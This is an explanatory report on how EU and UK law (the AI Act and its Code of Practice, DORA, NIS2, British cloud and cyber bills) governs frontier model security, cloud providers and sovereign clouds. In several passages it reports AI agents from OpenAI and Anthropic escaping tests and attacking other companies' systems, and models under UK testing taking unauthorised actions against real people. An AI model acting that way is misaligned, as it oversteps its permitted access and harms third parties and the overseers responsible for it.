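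## European and British rules for model developers and cloud providers

American agencies mostly have to persuade developers to improve their security, while the European Union can order them to. But the most important developers and the three largest cloud providers are American. Britain has a well-regarded testing institute but no law on frontier models. The EU and Britain have both passed laws for supervising cloud providers directly, mainly because banks depend on them.

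### The legal duty to protect a model

The EU's AI Act has taken effect in stages since 2024. Its strictest rules for developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly capable models that could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. A cluster of 30,000 H100 chips, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, would pass that number in about ten days.

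The developer of such a model must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. It must also assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirm that the rules cover anyone who develops a model and puts it on the European market, wherever the developer is based.

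The duty falls on the developer even if Amazon owns the data center, so Anthropic has to pass part of it on to Amazon by contract. The Act gives the Commission no equivalent power over Amazon as a cloud provider, although Amazon has its own duties as a model developer.

### Security goals under the Code of Practice

"Adequate" is vague, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way.

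Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal has to include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. This requirement is close to RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. A template from METR, apparently based on an earlier draft of the Code, named SL3 as the minimum. The final Code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that developers can compare their measures with. A developer that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services should plan for them too, but the Code lets each developer decide which attackers to expect.

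An appendix lists the measures. Developers should keep a register of every device and location that stores a model's weights, encrypt the stored copies, and limit how quickly software with access to the weights can output data. They should check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read the weights, and use confidential computing "as appropriate". A developer may replace a listed measure with another that serves the same purpose, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

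Some of the measures apply to rented data centres. For example, Anthropic's register would have to include the copies of Claude on Amazon's Bedrock. It is less clear whether the background checks apply there, because the Code describes them as protection against insiders who seek "work-related access with the Signatory". A technician who replaces chips in an Amazon data centre works for Amazon, not the developer, so the developer could argue that it doesn't have to vet that person.

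The security commitment doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline is two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July 2026, five days after it concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

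Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page that the European Commission keeps up to date, also lists Anthropic as a signatory. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. The list includes none of the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distillation in February. All these companies must still obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe.

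Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed as developers of their own models, so signing doesn't commit them to protecting the weights that Anthropic or OpenAI keep in their data centres.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to correct a problem, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

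The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it requested information from more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Most of the questions concerned copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests.

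The Commission's safety questions covered how developers physically protect their models and guard against theft by people or other AI systems, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays an interview with Virkkunen. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside testers and how they monitor models after release. The developers have replied, but the Commission has not published their answers.

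OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the summer's attacks by their agents before the public heard of them, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

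In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules or taken a model off the market.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

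The agents attacked other companies' systems during tests, and one of OpenAI's models had not been released. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act therefore doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. A Commission official answered that the Act does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

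The Act's text partly supports each side. The exemption is broad but does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a developer could reply that it never meant to run its test in those conditions. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development". That wording would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before launch, though it could refer to developing new versions of a model already on sale.

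The answer also matters for weight theft, because a new model is most valuable to a thief in the months before its release, when nobody can get it any other way. If the exemption covers that whole period, the legal duty to protect the model starts only after the most dangerous time has passed. The Code's security commitments avoid this problem because they cover the "entire model lifecycle", but only signatories have made them.

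The Commission may also struggle to check what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The AI Office had about 140 staff in spring 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing models. Testing can show what a model can do, but inspectors would have to examine Amazon's systems to find out whether an Amazon administrator could copy the model's weights.

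### Inspecting the clouds that banks use

European financial supervisors can already inspect Amazon's systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets them directly supervise technology companies that Europe's financial sector can't easily do without. In November 2025 they designated 19, including the European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list also included Oracle, IBM, SAP and the data-centre operator Equinix, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

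One of the EU's three financial authorities leads supervision of each company. It can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. It can inspect a site outside the EU only if the company consents and the foreign government does not object. If a company refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the authority can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide sales for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with annual sales of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

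The authority can only recommend changes to a provider's security, and the provider may refuse if it explains why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend the service or end their contracts. Like the Pentagon's ban on dealing with Anthropic, this power relies on pressure through other companies, and it has a similar weakness. A bank may need years to move its systems, so ordering several large banks to leave Azure could cause the disruption that DORA was meant to prevent.

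DORA can still help protect frontier models. If inspectors make Amazon replace its signing keys more often, an AI developer that uses the same log-in system benefits along with the banks. But a cluster that only trains models provides no service to a bank, and its owner could reasonably object if financial inspectors asked to see it.

The NIS2 Directive applies more widely, covering cloud providers and data-centre operators whoever their customers are, along with hospitals, power companies and many others. It doesn't list AI developers as a separate category. Covered organisations must manage security risks, including those from their suppliers. They must also give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. If these rules had applied to the 2023 breach of Microsoft's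 cloud, the company would have had to give its first warning well before it worked out that the hackers had a signing key.

NIS2 works through national law, and a cloud provider normally answers to the country where it has its main European establishment. Amazon's European cloud company is in Luxembourg, and Microsoft's and Google's are in Ireland. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission formally warned 19 countries, including these two, for not having fully adopted the directive. A German hospital that uses one of these providers therefore depends partly on how quickly and strictly a much smaller country applies the directive.

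The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these laws as a solid framework that can withstand new threats if governments implement it effectively. Some members of the European Parliament doubt this. In Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, a senior Commission official concedes that talks on a revised Cybersecurity Act could reveal gaps, including some related to AI.

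### Britain's voluntary tests

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with developers' agreement. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers accepted that governments should be able to test their models before release, and the institute began work that month under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute. The government has since signed non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to cooperate on security research or share technical information. Like its American counterpart CAISI, the institute can't make a developer hand over a model or delay a launch.

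Developers cooperate partly because the institute is good at finding weaknesses that they want to know about before their customers do. Their cooperation depends on trust, because a developer that loses confidence in the institute can stop sending it models. The institute put that trust at risk in July 2026, when models it was testing took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

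The UK government promised in 2024 to place binding requirements on "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI systems, but no such law is in force. It has instead published a voluntary code, the *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. A developer that adopts the code must investigate the security of any external provider it works with, and should make sure that the provider follows the code too. The developer would therefore have to ask its cloud provider some of the questions that European supervisors can ask directly.

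### Britain's rules for clouds and data centres

British financial regulators can have more direct power over a cloud provider than their European counterparts. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then investigate the company, direct it to take or stop an action, and restrict its services to financial firms. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the delay and wanted major AI and cloud providers designated in 2026.

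Cloud providers already have some security duties in Britain under regulations from 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, extends these rules to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if they serve only their owner's business. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so these thresholds equal roughly 1,400 and 14,000 chips, not counting the power used for cooling. A frontier developer that left the cloud and built its own data centre in Britain would probably still be covered.

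The bill would require operators to report serious incidents within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72. The most serious breaches could bring fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide sales. Ministers could direct an operator to act against a threat to national security. The bill covers network and system security but sets no specific standard for model weights.

| Law | Who has to comply | What authorities can do | Main gap for frontier AI |
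|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | Demand information, test or restrict models, fine developers | No duty on a cloud provider as landlord |
| DORA | Technology suppliers critical to EU finance | Inspect, recommend changes, order banks to suspend a service | Only covers services to finance |
| NIS2 | Cloud providers, data centres and many others | Audit, give binding instructions, fine companies | Depends on national authorities |
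| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Investigate, give directions, restrict services to finance | Nobody designated by January 2026 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Larger data centres, among others | Inspect, direct and fine operators | No standard for model weights |

### Could Europe lose access?

Europeans also worry that an American company or the US government will cut off their access to cloud services. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said that it had never stopped providing services to the court as a whole, but European officials still worried that the same thing could happen to them.

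The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models was stronger evidence. European customers lost access within hours as a side effect of a dispute in Washington, and a friendly government could cut them off again.

A shutdown of ordinary cloud services is much less likely. Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn a great deal in Europe, and American companies with European offices would suffer as well. Precautions can still be justified if a shutdown would stop hospitals and tax offices from working. Access to a frontier model is easier to withdraw, but for now fewer essential services would fail without it.

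The Commission can legally take a dangerous model off the European market, but this threat is weaker because European companies that rely on the model would lose access to it. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could also worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A fine would let European companies keep using the model, but it could still worsen relations with Trump.

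### What sovereign clouds can and can't do

Cloud providers have responded with "sovereign" services, designed to keep European data and operations under European control. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. A separate German company runs the service, and Amazon says it can keep operating if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. In other services, a European company operates the machines and licenses the software from an American one.

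| Service | Who operates it | Whose cloud software | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | A German company that Amazon owns | Amazon's | American authorities could put pressure on the parent company |
| Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft, with European staff overseeing remote access | Microsoft's | American authorities could put pressure on Microsoft |
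| Bleu, in France | Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft's | Microsoft might have to stop sending updates |
| S3NS, in France | Thales | Google's | Google might have to stop sending updates |
| OVHcloud and other European providers | European companies | Largely their own or open-source | They still need American chips, and closed frontier models may not be available |

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored, including in Europe. Microsoft executive Anton Carniaux told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French approval, though he said this had not happened. Customers can encrypt their data and keep the keys themselves, which helps protect stored files but doesn't stop anyone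 from switching off the service.

A European operator such as Bleu offers better protection against a shutdown because its own staff control the machines. If Microsoft stopped sending updates, Bleu could keep running the software it had, but the service would gradually become less secure without fixes for new flaws.

Sovereign clouds help least with access to closed frontier models. If Claude ran on a French operator's machines, an order like the one in June would still forbid Anthropic from supplying the model to foreigners, and the operator would probably lose its licence to use it. The operator could physically keep the model running, but would risk American penalties, including restrictions on the chips it needs.

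Developers also have a security reason to keep control of the encryption keys, because they can make a stolen encrypted copy of a model useless by destroying the keys. The same keys let a developer cut off a European customer, such as a French hospital, from the model. A customer that wants protection from the developer's government would want someone in Europe to hold the keys, but the developer would then have to trust the keyholder to respond to a theft.

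Europe can avoid this conflict by using models with openly published weights, which nobody can withdraw from a computer that already has them. According to the European Commission, such models can already improve Europe's cyber defences, but frontier capabilities are mainly developed elsewhere. Virkkunen wants Europe to build its own foundation models faster so it doesn't depend on American or Chinese ones. France's Mistral already develops models, but a European company that trains on Nvidia chips still depends on American export policy.

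The EU also plans a Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission announced its plans in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Act was still a proposal in July 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states usually take more than a year to agree on such a law. More European data centres would help with ordinary computing sooner than with frontier AI, because building a competitive model also takes researchers and billions of euros for training.

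For now the EU negotiates for access to US models. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the Commission's July action plan as mostly recommendations and notes that it relies on such arrangements. These arrangements let European defenders look for flaws with the best available tools, but only as long as both the developer and the American government allow it.
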